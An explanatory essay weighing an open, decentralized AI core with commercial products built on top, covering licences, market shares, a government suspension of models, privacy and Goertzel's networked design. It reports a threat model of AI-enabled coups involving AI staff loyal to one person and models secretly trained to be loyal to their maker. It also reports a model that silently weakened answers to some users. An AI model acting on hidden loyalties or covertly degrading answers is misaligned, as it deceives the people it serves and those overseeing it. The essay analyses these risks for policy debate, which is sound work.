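# Arguments for and against an open, decentralized AI core with commercial applications on top

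## What the two-layer proposal says

The two-layer proposal would divide the development of artificial intelligence into a shared core layer and a commercial application layer. The core layer is a general-purpose model, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects, along with whatever people need to make and run it. Anyone may use the core, and no single company or government controls it. The application layer consists of the products and services that companies build on a core model and sell. Supporters hope this division will keep a few firms or states from controlling advanced AI while still letting companies make money from it.

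A firm that sells software to hospitals might download a model from the core for free and train it further on several thousand discharge letters, so that it learns how doctors write them. The firm would install the result on each hospital's own servers, which keeps patient records in the building, and charge a yearly fee for the tool, updates and telephone support. A rival could download the same core model and compete on price or quality. The firm could instead rent a closed model, which customers can reach only through its developer's app or programming interface, but the developer could then raise the price, withdraw the model or refuse to serve the firm.

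### The contents of each layer

A core has five ingredients:

- Compute: the specialised chips, data centres and electricity that it takes to train a model and run it.
- Data: the text, images, code and records from which the model learns.
- Code: the programs that carry out the training and those that run the finished model.
- Weights: the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run and alter the model.
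- Protocols: shared technical rules that let different owners' computers, models and products work together, much as web standards let any browser open any site.

All of these except compute are information, which costs almost nothing to copy. An open core can therefore give the hospital software firm its weights for free, but the firm must still pay for the chips that run them.

Companies in the application layer take a raw model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to fit it to one job. They also host it on fast, reliable machines, take responsibility when it fails, and find the customers. Fine-tuning can be very cheap. Kari Briski, Nvidia's vice-president for open models, told an audience in December 2026 that the company CodeRabbit had spent only $100 tuning one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, according to 杨 (2026), in *英伟达：开源 AI 正掀起一场软件界的工业革命*.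 Nvidia sells the chips used for this work, so the example is probably flattering. The experience of a buyer, the telecom company AT&T, carries more weight. It has replaced closed models with open ones, some of them Chinese, for particular tasks. Open models handle about 25 percent of its AI use, and the company expects that share to reach 80 percent, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*.

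### Copying, training and rule-making

The phrase "open and decentralized" covers three questions: who may copy the core, who trains it, and who decides its rules. A system can be open or decentralized in any one of these respects without being so in the other two.

Open models differ in what their developers release and what their licences allow. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. Open-source AI is a stricter term, for models released with weights, code and enough information about their data for others to study and rebuild them. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) argues that science and society need the stricter kind. In his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds such models, distinguished permissive licences, which let people use, modify and sell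 a model freely, from custom ones, which add conditions. The licence of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires businesses that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue. Google's terms for its first three generations of Gemma models let the company restrict use remotely. Courts have tested few of these conditions.

Kimi K3 can also be copied but lacks the other two properties. Anyone can download it and make a fork, an independent copy they can run and change without permission. But Moonshot alone trained the original and will decide what goes into its successor. Yann LeCun, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who left Meta to start his own company, describes the general situation in AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI*: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

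Many parties can help train a model while one party controls it. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changed weights, which a coordinator combines. Twenty hospitals could train a diagnostic model for a company this way without any patient record leaving its hospital, and the company could then keep the finished weights and sell access to them. A central point of Kersic and Turkanovic's (2024) survey, *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence*, is that spreading computation over many machines does not spread control if one central server directs the work. Decentralized training, in which computers in many places with different owners train one model over the internet, also leaves open who decides what the model learns and who receives it.

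Finally, shared rules don't require public weights or many trainers. A group of banks could give every member a vote in electing a board to set the rules for a fraud-detection model, then hire a single laboratory to train it and share the weights only among themselves.

The properties can also conflict. A core that anyone may fork is hard to capture, because dissatisfied users can leave with a copy. Capture here means a small group's lasting control of a body meant to serve many. But such a core is also hard to govern, because rules about what a model may do bind people who use it through a service, while someone with a full copy can ignore them. Much of the variety among actual proposals comes from how their designers handle this tradeoff.

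### Four forms of the proposal

In the simplest form of the proposal, which already exists, some companies release model weights and others build on them. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) asks American policymakers to protect this arrangement and to encourage "robust application layers" above it. Its more than two hundred signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The letter's main commercial argument is that customers who hold the weights cannot get locked into one provider and can use cheap specialised models for routine work, saving the most expensive ones for hard problems. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

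The signatories have money at stake, and Nvidia's interest is the plainest. In August 2026 it released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which companies can download, modify and use for free, and its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, expected free AI to raise demand for chips (*Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model*, International Business Times, 2026). Economists call this commoditizing a complement, in which a seller gains when a product used alongside its own becomes cheap. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on every side has kept the debate shallow. Such letters are weak evidence about risk, although an interested party can still be right.

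A second form of the proposal would split an existing company. *Breaking Up OpenAI*, published in 2025 by the investment firm Nomi Capital, proposes dividing OpenAI into two organisations. A nonprofit, the "AGI Trust", would do research and release open models. A separate for-profit company would sell products and could use any developer's models in them. The nonprofit would be funded by philanthropy, public grants, licensing and a stake of 10 to 25 percent in the product company, worth $30 billion to $75 billion at OpenAI's valuation at the time. The proposal comes from an investor, and part of its appeal is to investors, since the product company would no longer bear the cost of training. One weakness is that, to preserve the value of OpenAI's past spending, the product company could receive advanced or priority access to new models for a limited period, during which the core would not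 be equally open to everyone. OpenAI has kept its models and products together.

In the third form, many organisations jointly pay for the core. *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that a company gives up more by releasing its best model as models become more expensive to train and more profitable to sell. Companies that depend on open models will then want a secure supply. A company that would never spend billions of dollars on its own model might pay a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost for early access and some say over decisions such as which model sizes to offer. Lambert thinks a consortium is inevitable, but his instinct is that it will fail, because good training runs need a single team with a single purpose and a consortium has to please all its members.

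The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry in 2026 with LeCun as its chief science adviser. Participants are to train a shared base model, keep their own data, and then build "sovereign" versions suited to their own languages, laws and industries. Representatives of the major contributors will sit on its board. Explaining the project's purpose, LeCun told a United Nations audience that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants, that every assistant has biases, and that a society therefore needs a variety of assistants for the same reason that it needs a varied press (speech transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). Governments, companies and charities could each fine-tune the common model for the people they serve. Tapestry aims at all three properties at once, though its plan is still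 partly centralised. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, participants send their weights to a central server that averages them.

The fourth form replaces the board with a decentralized network, which many independent operators run under shared rules. The network often keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central bookkeeper. Such networks commonly issue governance tokens, tradable units that give their holders votes over the rules. SingularityNET, led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, runs a marketplace where developers offer AI services. With partners such as Fetch.ai, it aims to let anyone develop, connect and improve intelligent systems, IT Brief Australia reported. Bittensor pays tokens to operators who supply machine-learning work that other operators rate as useful. The founders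 who propose these networks usually hold tokens whose price depends on the networks' success. The projects have also had modest funds. SingularityNET put $53 million into a supercomputer, according to Digital Money Box's *‘In ‘93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized’*, while the leading laboratories were spending billions. Kersic and Turkanovic reviewed 71 studies in 2024 and found no widely adopted decentralized network for AI.

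Some academic supporters keep the network but give the blockchain a smaller role. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, Singh, Lu and colleagues propose layered protocols modeled on the internet's, so that a hospital with records and a laboratory with chips could cooperate without a company in the middle. They consider blockchains and open-source software useful but insufficient, because AI also needs data and computing power that their owners cannot simply publish.

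### Precedents and OpenAI's change of course

The idea of a free core under commercial products comes from software. The free software movement, which gained a foundation in 1985, held that users have a moral right to run, study, change and share programs. The open source movement of 1998 argued for much the same freedoms on practical grounds, as a better way to build software. Linux, the operating system that volunteers and companies maintain together, is the usual proof that this works. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that it runs on over 96 percent of the top million web servers and on all of the 500 fastest supercomputers. LeCun expects AI to develop the same way. In the late 1990s, he says, a new internet business had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems, but within a few years cheap hardware and open software had replaced them.

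The parallel works well for the application layer but less well for the core. Volunteers can improve Linux on home computers, whereas training a leading model takes far more computing power. The internet is also an awkward precedent. Its protocols are open and belong to no one, yet Kersic and Turkanovic point out that a small number of companies still came to control the platforms built on them.

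AI research was fairly open until recently. Google and Facebook gave away the software tools that most of the field relied on, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI, founded in 2015, made openness part of its name. Its founding statement described research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Elon Musk, one of the founders, said the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI."

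*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examined whether open AI development was wise. Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work on the question. He argued that a laboratory can be more or less open about its code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and that the consequences differ for each. He expected more openness to do good in the short run, mostly by spreading existing techniques. The medium-run effect on progress was unclear, since companies might invest less in ideas they could not keep to themselves. They would still have some reason to invest, and one of Bostrom's examples, a firm that gives its software away to sell consulting and technical support, anticipates the two-layer proposal.

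The long-run argument is that openness could make the race to build advanced AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will work close to the front. Suppose that making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work. A developer with a long lead can do that work and stay ahead, but in a close race, a developer who does it will fall behind somebody less careful. But a close race also makes it less likely that one group will monopolise what advanced AI produces, and Bostrom did not claim to know which effect would dominate. It was also unclear who would gain influence. If chips are the bottleneck, power over AI will tend to follow existing wealth and state power, but if the bottleneck is a last clever idea, openness could let a small group win by adding it to what everyone has shared. Bostrom favoured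 openness about safety methods and goals, and was warier of it for code and science.

Bostrom used "openness" as shorthand for the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific insights. In most open-weight releases today, developers publish the finished model but withhold much of the data and method behind it. Compared with full publication, this probably helps rivals catch up less and helps ordinary users more, so his conclusions about racing do not carry over unchanged.

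OpenAI, meanwhile, became less open. In 2019 it delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, citing the danger of deceptive and abusive text at scale. It did not release the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-4, and in February 2023 it said in a statement that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness" (quoted in an essay from Chatham House, a London policy institute, that argues for openness). Its public reason was safety, but critics suspected commercial motives. An email disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against the company, and reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that commercial considerations played a part at least in its thinking about when to release models. In the October 2022 email, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the board that the company publish a model of roughly GPT-3's ability before a competitor did, partly because this "makes it harder for new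 efforts to get funded." OpenAI published open weights again in August 2025, with its gpt-oss models, but kept its strongest models closed.

### The position in December 2026

The strongest models available to the public are closed and come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models trail them by some months, and most come from China: Moonshot's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. In the summer of 2026 LeCun saw "no credible provider of open AI platforms from the West anymore", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. That was less true by the autumn. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, though under a licence with a revenue threshold, and Lambert and Brand (2026) discussed Amazon's new Ergo in *Podcast #21* at the start of December. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) judged in November that Inkling 2 Small, from the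 American company Thinking Machines, was the best Western open-weight model in some time but still far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Nearly every one of these models comes from a single company, which chose the data, paid for the chips and can stop releasing weights at any time. Today's open models therefore offer the right to copy, often with conditions, but little shared training or rule-making. Their funding is also fragile. Lambert expected much of Nvidia's money for open models to disappear after Huang resigned in November 2026.

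### Where the positions part

Supporters of free copying argue that an open core weakens the few firms that could otherwise set prices, cut off customers and decide what everyone's AI may do. Supporters of networks share that aim but would rather spread a model across many operators, so that people can use it but nobody can take a full copy. Like opponents of open release, they worry that someone with a full copy can remove its safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Other critics think openness changes too little, because whoever has the chips and the customers keeps the power even if the weights are open. Critics of consortia and token networks object that a few members or large token holders will take control of them.

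These positions rest partly on values and partly on checkable facts, such as the capability gap, which is how far in time the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. A short gap helps the open core limit the power of closed developers, but it also gives anyone access to nearly the strongest abilities, so supporters cannot claim that benefit along with the safety of a long gap. The danger also depends on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, and on whether the same model helps attackers or defenders more. For the more ambitious forms of the proposal, the open questions are whether computers with many owners can train a leading model, who would pay for it, and whether votes over its rules would stay widely distributed once they are worth money.

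## The case that an open core limits concentrated power

People who make this case fear that a handful of companies will decide who may use advanced AI and for what. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, describes a "permissioned frontier", where researchers and founders can reach the strongest systems only if a private company lets them in. He accepts that advanced AI could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and he doesn't think AI should be open no matter the risk. But he thinks people worried about misuse have come to treat concentration as a safety measure, and he sees it as a danger in itself. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, went further, telling TIME in 2023 that the biggest risk was for a few people to hold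 all the power and understanding.

An open core could limit that control. It gives customers an alternative that holds prices down, and it keeps working when a company or government cuts off a closed model. People can use it privately, and outsiders can examine it. Some researchers also fear that a small group with sole control of advanced AI could take over a country.

### The July 2026 letter and its signatories

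The open letter that Microsoft published is the broadest statement of the case. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia shared it to oppose a possible American ban on Chinese open models. The signatories argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure, whereas open weights create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as among model developers. They want the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation helps smaller developers catch up with larger ones, so it matters to anyone who wants more than a few suppliers.

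Park's *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn't Show* reports that about 25 companies initially signed the open letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined as the list grew. Anthropic does not appear on the longer list.

Other signatories besides Nvidia would also profit from the policy. AMD and Intel sell chips, while Meta, Mistral and others make open models. Konwinski's companies, Databricks and Perplexity, both signed too. Nvidia also has ties to two of the best-known individual advocates. It is an investor in Yann LeCun's company AMI, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In September it agreed to buy Delangue's Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, a deal expected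 to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. Even so, the purchase would give the leading chip seller control of the main distribution point for open models, which seems at odds with the movement's opposition to concentration.

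Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation trains activists to use AI and does not sell chips or models. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, he welcomed Huang's return to Nvidia after the resignation that had alarmed supporters of open models in November.

### How concentrated the market is

Three companies account for about 88 percent of American businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, according to one figure offered as proof of concentration. The figure comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic. In November 2025 Menlo asked 495 AI decision-makers at American companies what share of their AI work they did with each model. It weighted the answers by the scale of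 each company's applications, compared them with published financial results where it could, and used them to estimate spending.

The report calls the 88 percent a share of usage, but its method note describes an estimate of dollars spent. Open models are usually cheaper, so their share of spending understates their share of usage. The estimate may also entirely miss companies that run downloaded models on their own servers, since they pay no interface fee.

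Menlo's mid-2025 survey put the same three companies at 77 percent, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. That survey measured usage instead of spending, as Menlo Ventures (2025) noted, so some of the apparent rise to 88 percent may come from the change of method. Langfuse (2025), whose software helps developers monitor AI applications, reported a similar total but a very different ranking.

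| Source and date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 (usage) | 32% | 25% | 20% | 77% |
| Langfuse, September 2025 | 7.3% | 55.3% | 13.1% | 75.7% |
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 (estimated spending) | 40% | 27% | 21% | 88% |

The investment firm a16z, which signed the July letter, also found OpenAI well ahead, with about 56 percent of business spending. Which company leads therefore depends heavily on whom the surveyors ask. In both the Menlo and Langfuse figures, three companies had at least three quarters of the market in late 2025, but the trend among the rest differs. Tully and colleagues found that open models' share had fallen from 19 to 11 percent in a year, while Langfuse's "other" category, which mixes open and closed models, grew from 10 to 24 percent.

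These numbers are a year old, and open models have improved a lot since. Delangue said in July 2026 that companies move away from closed models because of cost once they go from experiments to regular use, according to a summary by Podcast Alpha (2026). He is in a good position to observe this, though his company benefits if others believe it. AT&T's plan to move most of its AI use to open models fits what he describes, but one large buyer's plan doesn't show what share of the market open models have.

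A market can also be concentrated at one moment without any company gaining lasting control. In Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. Start-ups took 63 percent of revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36 percent the year before. So start-ups can do well selling applications even when the core is mostly closed, and customers can already use one closed supplier as leverage against another. Supporters of an open core therefore have to show what an open model adds to that competition.

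### A limit on what closed suppliers can charge

An open model can lower a customer's bill even if the customer never uses it. Suppose a company's application earns 100 a month with a closed model, before the model's fee. With an open model, the application would earn 80 and running the model would cost 10, leaving 70. The company will therefore pay at most 30 for the closed model, because above that it would make more by switching. If the application earned only 40 with a worse open model, switching would leave 30, and the closed supplier could charge up to 70. With no alternative, the supplier could charge almost 100.

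In general, the highest fee a closed model's owner can charge an application equals what the application earns with the closed model, minus what it earns with the open one, plus the cost of running the open one. The open model therefore offers less protection as the closed model's lead in capability grows. It offers the least to customers who need the best model, and Tully and colleagues found that buyers of coding tools in particular will pay more for better performance.

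The cost of switching also raises the limit. If rewriting software and retraining staff to use the open model cost the equivalent of 15 a month, the closed supplier in the first example could charge 45 instead of 30. Only 11 percent of teams in Menlo's mid-2025 survey had changed provider in the past year. That could be because switching is hard or because the threat of switching already keeps suppliers' prices reasonable, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

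Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, thinks easy switching matters more than the licence on any model. His example is 1990s web servers, the programs that send web pages to browsers. Netscape and Microsoft each built as many features as they could into one product. The volunteers behind Apache, a free alternative, kept theirs small and let anyone add new parts without permission, and within a few years it was the most popular server. O'Reilly thinks AI needs the same separation between the model, the software that directs it and the application, and he calls open weights only "table stakes" for that. He counts Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting applications to tools and data, as progress even though Anthropic's models are closed.

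O'Reilly's colleague Addy Osmani told him that almost none of the people he works with change a model's weights, but they constantly rewrite the instructions and tools around it. If that is typical, shared protocols may help most application companies more than the right to alter a model. But protocols only make it easier to leave a supplier, so companies also need an alternative to switch to.

Another closed model can also limit a supplier's fee. In the example above, if a second closed supplier's model earned 95 and cost 15, the company would keep 80, so the first supplier could charge at most 20. The open model would then have no effect on the price, but it would still be harder to take away. A closed rival can raise its fee later or enter the customer's own market, whereas a company that holds a copy of the open model's weights can keep running them, and many hosts can compete to run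 them for it.

An application company whose supplier is also its competitor has an obvious reason to build on an open model. The makers of the programming tool Cursor grew by offering whichever leading model programmers preferred, including Anthropic's, but Anthropic also sells a competing product, Claude Code. Tully and colleagues report that Cursor used Alibaba's open Qwen model as the base for a model of its own. Critics reply that the competing supplier still has the advantage, because power lies with whoever owns the chips and has the customers.

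### Access that no one can withdraw

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers learned twice within about two weeks that someone else could change what their model would do. The company released Claude Fable 5, a version of its strongest model, Mythos 5, with more safeguards. It included a measure that silently weakened answers to people who seemed to be doing research on language models. After protests, Anthropic agreed to tell users when this happened but kept the restriction. Ng (2026), in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, compares the restriction to Google barring people from using its search engine to research rival search engines. Konwinski objects more to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make this decision than to the decision itself.

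On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the rule covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer, though its older models stayed available.

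Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the company had seen one such technique, which had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. The letter gave no details of the government's concern. The department often uses such letters to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), the official responsible for export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to.

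In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and on July 1 Fable returned worldwide. In exchange for calmer relations, Anthropic promised to let federal officials test future models before release, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, DW reported.

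The suspension gave supporters of open models a clear example, because a company that had downloaded comparable weights would have kept working through all nineteen days. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called it a wake-up call for Europe, and LeCun told an audience that companies had grown wary of models that politicians could switch off, according to French Tech Journal. Anastasia Stasenko, whose French company Pleias makes open models, writes in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* that European leaders had believed they could own the application layer and let others pay for the layer beneath it. In her view, that belief failed when Washington switched the lower layer off.

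The episode is weaker evidence that customers needed open weights in particular. They lost Anthropic's two best models but could still use its older ones or buy from OpenAI or Google, and an open substitute would have been weaker than what they had lost. A second closed supplier protects customers well against one company's decisions, but offers little protection against the US government, because all three leading suppliers are American and the same department could write to each of them. Foreign customers therefore have the best reason to want their own copy of a model's weights.

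A copy doesn't protect them completely, because it stays as it was when it was downloaded while closed models improve. A government can also forbid companies to use or host certain open models, the kind of ban the July letter's signatories were trying to prevent. A ban wouldn't erase the copies, but it would deter most law-abiding businesses from using them. Critics who worry about misuse also object to the fact that no one can recall a model. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a clear and fair process set out in law.

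### Privacy from companies and states

Gladstein asks readers to picture a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who must plan a protest overnight and needs AI to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers, where staff can read them. A government can demand the records, or a spy or dishonest employee can steal them. If she downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her laptop, her questions stay on the laptop.

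The danger Gladstein describes can arise even if the company means well. Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of Fable 5 for 30 days to study and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. That policy may well prevent some harm, but it also creates a record that someone could demand or steal. Monitoring that helps a developer catch a criminal can also expose a dissident, and software can't easily determine which of the two a government is looking for.

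Gladstein points out that closed models also generally require a credit card from a bank the company trusts, which excludes many people under authoritarian governments. Anyone with an internet connection can download an open model for free.

His argument is strong in principle, but the tools it depends on aren't good enough yet. He concedes that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the personal assistants that activists need. The strongest open-weight models need far more powerful machines than a laptop, so most people would use them through a hosting company, which could read their questions much as OpenAI could. A dissident can choose a host in a friendly country, which is a real gain over having one or two suppliers, but she still has to trust that host. Running a model at home also doesn't protect her if the police seize the laptop or have already installed spyware on it.

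Gladstein's evidence comes from his foundation's work. Over the past year it has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, who have built apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for organising protests more securely. These cases show that AI is useful to people who oppose authoritarian governments. The privacy argument depends on how much of that work people can do on their own machines, and the cases provide less evidence about that.

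### Outside scrutiny of the model

A researcher who studies a closed model sends it questions and reads the answers. The developer can change the model between tests, filter its answers or close the researcher's account. A researcher who has the weights can repeat a test on an unchanged model, trace the calculations inside it, and retrain it to see what changes. Others can repeat the work on an identical copy. Konwinski sums up the principle as "Safety is error correction" and points to medicine and aviation, which became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

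Under Anthropic's hidden restriction on Fable 5, for example, a user would have had no way to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. Someone running a fixed set of weights on a private machine doesn't face this interference, because no company handles their questions.

O'Reilly adds that this problem is growing. Developers used to shape much of a product's behaviour with written instructions that outsiders could sometimes find and edit. He writes that developers train more of that behaviour into the weights with each new version, and outsiders can't see the weights of a closed model.

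Scrutiny of open models leaves two large gaps. Researchers can learn little from weights alone about the data and choices that produced them, a problem that AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) is meant to solve. Nor can they learn what a closed model will do by examining an open one, and the strongest systems are closed. Developers of closed models can arrange outside checks without publishing anything. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations attack its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. But those testers work at the developer's invitation, so they are less independent than a researcher with a copy of an open model.

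Konwinski proposes a research commons, a well-funded public effort that would give scientists leading models and enough computing power to study them. He expects it to have less money than the largest companies and hopes it will explore methods they overlook.

### If a small group alone controlled advanced AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the gravest form of concentrated power. Someone who wants to seize a state today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or raise the alarm. AI that does those jobs better than people would remove that obstacle. A handful of people, or even one person, could then take power, even in an established democracy. The argument concerns systems more capable than today's, so no past coup can confirm it, but each step is plausible. The paper describes three ways this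 could happen, and open weights would help prevent some much more than others.

**Loyal AI staff.** A president or general could replace human personnel with AI systems that obey that person alone. Armed drones would fire on a crowd if ordered to. Open weights offer almost no protection, because a citizen who has downloaded the same model still has no drones. Open weights could even help the leader. Bove recounts that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. A government with its own copy of a capable model would not need a supplier's consent and could train the model to stop refusing. Legal limits on how governments use AI, enforced by legislatures and courts, would offer better protection.

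**Secret loyalties.** The head of an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. Military robots that ran on it might pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Publishing the weights lets many independent experts look for such a loyalty, and publishing the data and training code would help them more. Finding a hidden behaviour among a model's billions of numbers is still very hard, and a loyalty hidden in a shared core would spread to every product built on top. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a plotter would have to corrupt them all. Buying from different companies would not give that protection if their products shared a core.

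If company executives or senior officials had exclusive access to a system with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, they could use it to gather power until they were able to stage a coup. Open weights help most against this threat because they give the plotters' opponents capable AI too. But the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they have released. If the best open model were six months behind the best public model, and a company's internal model were four months ahead of the public one, insiders would have a ten-month lead over people using open models. That lead could be decisive if AI began to speed up its own development.

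Davidson and colleagues also propose that developers share their strongest systems with several parties. A company could let legislators, courts, rival agencies and outside auditors use its internal model without publishing the weights. This would narrow the insiders' actual lead without giving everyone the same abilities. Releasing an older model would not narrow that lead. But whoever grants access can end it, and plotters would have good reason to do so just before they acted. This can happen quickly, as when Anthropic's customers lost access to two models within hours of a single letter.

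An open core is most useful against a coup as a fallback. It can't reveal what insiders are doing or disarm an army of machines, so preventing a coup depends mainly on oversight and shared access. If those fail, people resisting it will at least have AI that the plotters can't switch off.

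## The case for a networked core that no one can copy whole

Companies and governments can't switch off a model that someone has downloaded, whether that person is a dissident or a terrorist. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Ben Goertzel proposes a core that many people would run together but nobody could copy whole. Goertzel heads SingularityNET and has promoted decentralized AI since the 1990s. Among advocates of a decentralized core who take misuse seriously, he makes the fullest argument, in this essay and its sequel.

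He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, and the period after such systems begin to improve themselves. He thinks it is too much to demand that AI share all human values. At minimum, he wants "acatastrophe", his word for AI that never destroys humanity or does it terrible harm, whatever else it cares about.

He doesn't trust companies or states to provide that minimum. He argues that companies ultimately serve their shareholders, that states ultimately serve their own power, and that outsiders can't see what either is doing with its AI. He also rejects ordinary open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can train away its safeguards.

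The leading laboratories' plans do not persuade Goertzel either. Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or pause AI development, with countries checking on one another. That could work only if advanced AI needs data centres large enough for inspectors to find, and Goertzel points out that Anthropic doubts there is time to set up such a system. OpenAI wants the United States to lead in AI and wants defensive uses to grow faster than offensive ones. Goertzel replies that anyone with the weights can train a preference for defence out of a model, and that the customer, who may be an army, decides how to use it.

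### Seven conditions

In Goertzel's view neither openness nor secrecy is safer in itself. The better choice depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges.

| Condition | Question | How the answer bears on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Will the first AGI need a giant, easily spotted computer? | If so, governments could watch and limit it. If it can run on ordinary machines, it will spread whatever they decide. |
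| Observability | Can people see what a system is doing, and whether it has changed its own code or someone has copied it? | Nobody can manage a danger they can't see, whether they run a company or a network. |
| Takeoff | Will self-improving AI advance gradually or suddenly? | After a gradual advance, the leader has a commercial advantage. After a sudden one, the leader might control everything. |
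| Forkability | Can one group take a copy and run it alone? | If so, the main danger is a bad actor with a copy. If not, it is bad government of the shared system. |
| Lead-scaling | Does a large network keep pulling ahead of small breakaway groups? | If so, the majority can contain a hostile group. If a small group can catch up cheaply, it can't. |
| Offense–defense | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more? | Wide access is safer where defenders can repair the harm, as with a hacked computer, than where they can't, as with a released virus. |
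| Stewardship | Do the people in charge want what is good for everyone, and are they competent? | A well-meaning group that can't keep up fails as badly as a selfish one. |

Goertzel designed his own system around these conditions. Its thinking part, Hyperon, is open-source software that combines neural networks, logical reasoning, and programs that improve by trial and selection. Hyperon keeps its knowledge in a web of linked facts, and *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) explains that programs in its language, MeTTa, are part of the same web. A Hyperon system can therefore examine and rewrite its own programs much as it would revise a fact. Hyperon would run on ASI:Chain, a blockchain that SingularityNET is building with partners, so that no single owner would control the machines.

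Goertzel expects this design to do well on observability, because people can read Hyperon's logical reasoning step by step, which they can't do with an ordinary language model. He doesn't claim to know how fast self-improving AI will advance, but he thinks Hyperon would change in small steps that people could follow. Thousands of independent operators could look for attacks and repair the damage, somewhat like an immune system. He also thinks a network that serves a mixture of its members' aims should come closer to the general good than a company or a state would.

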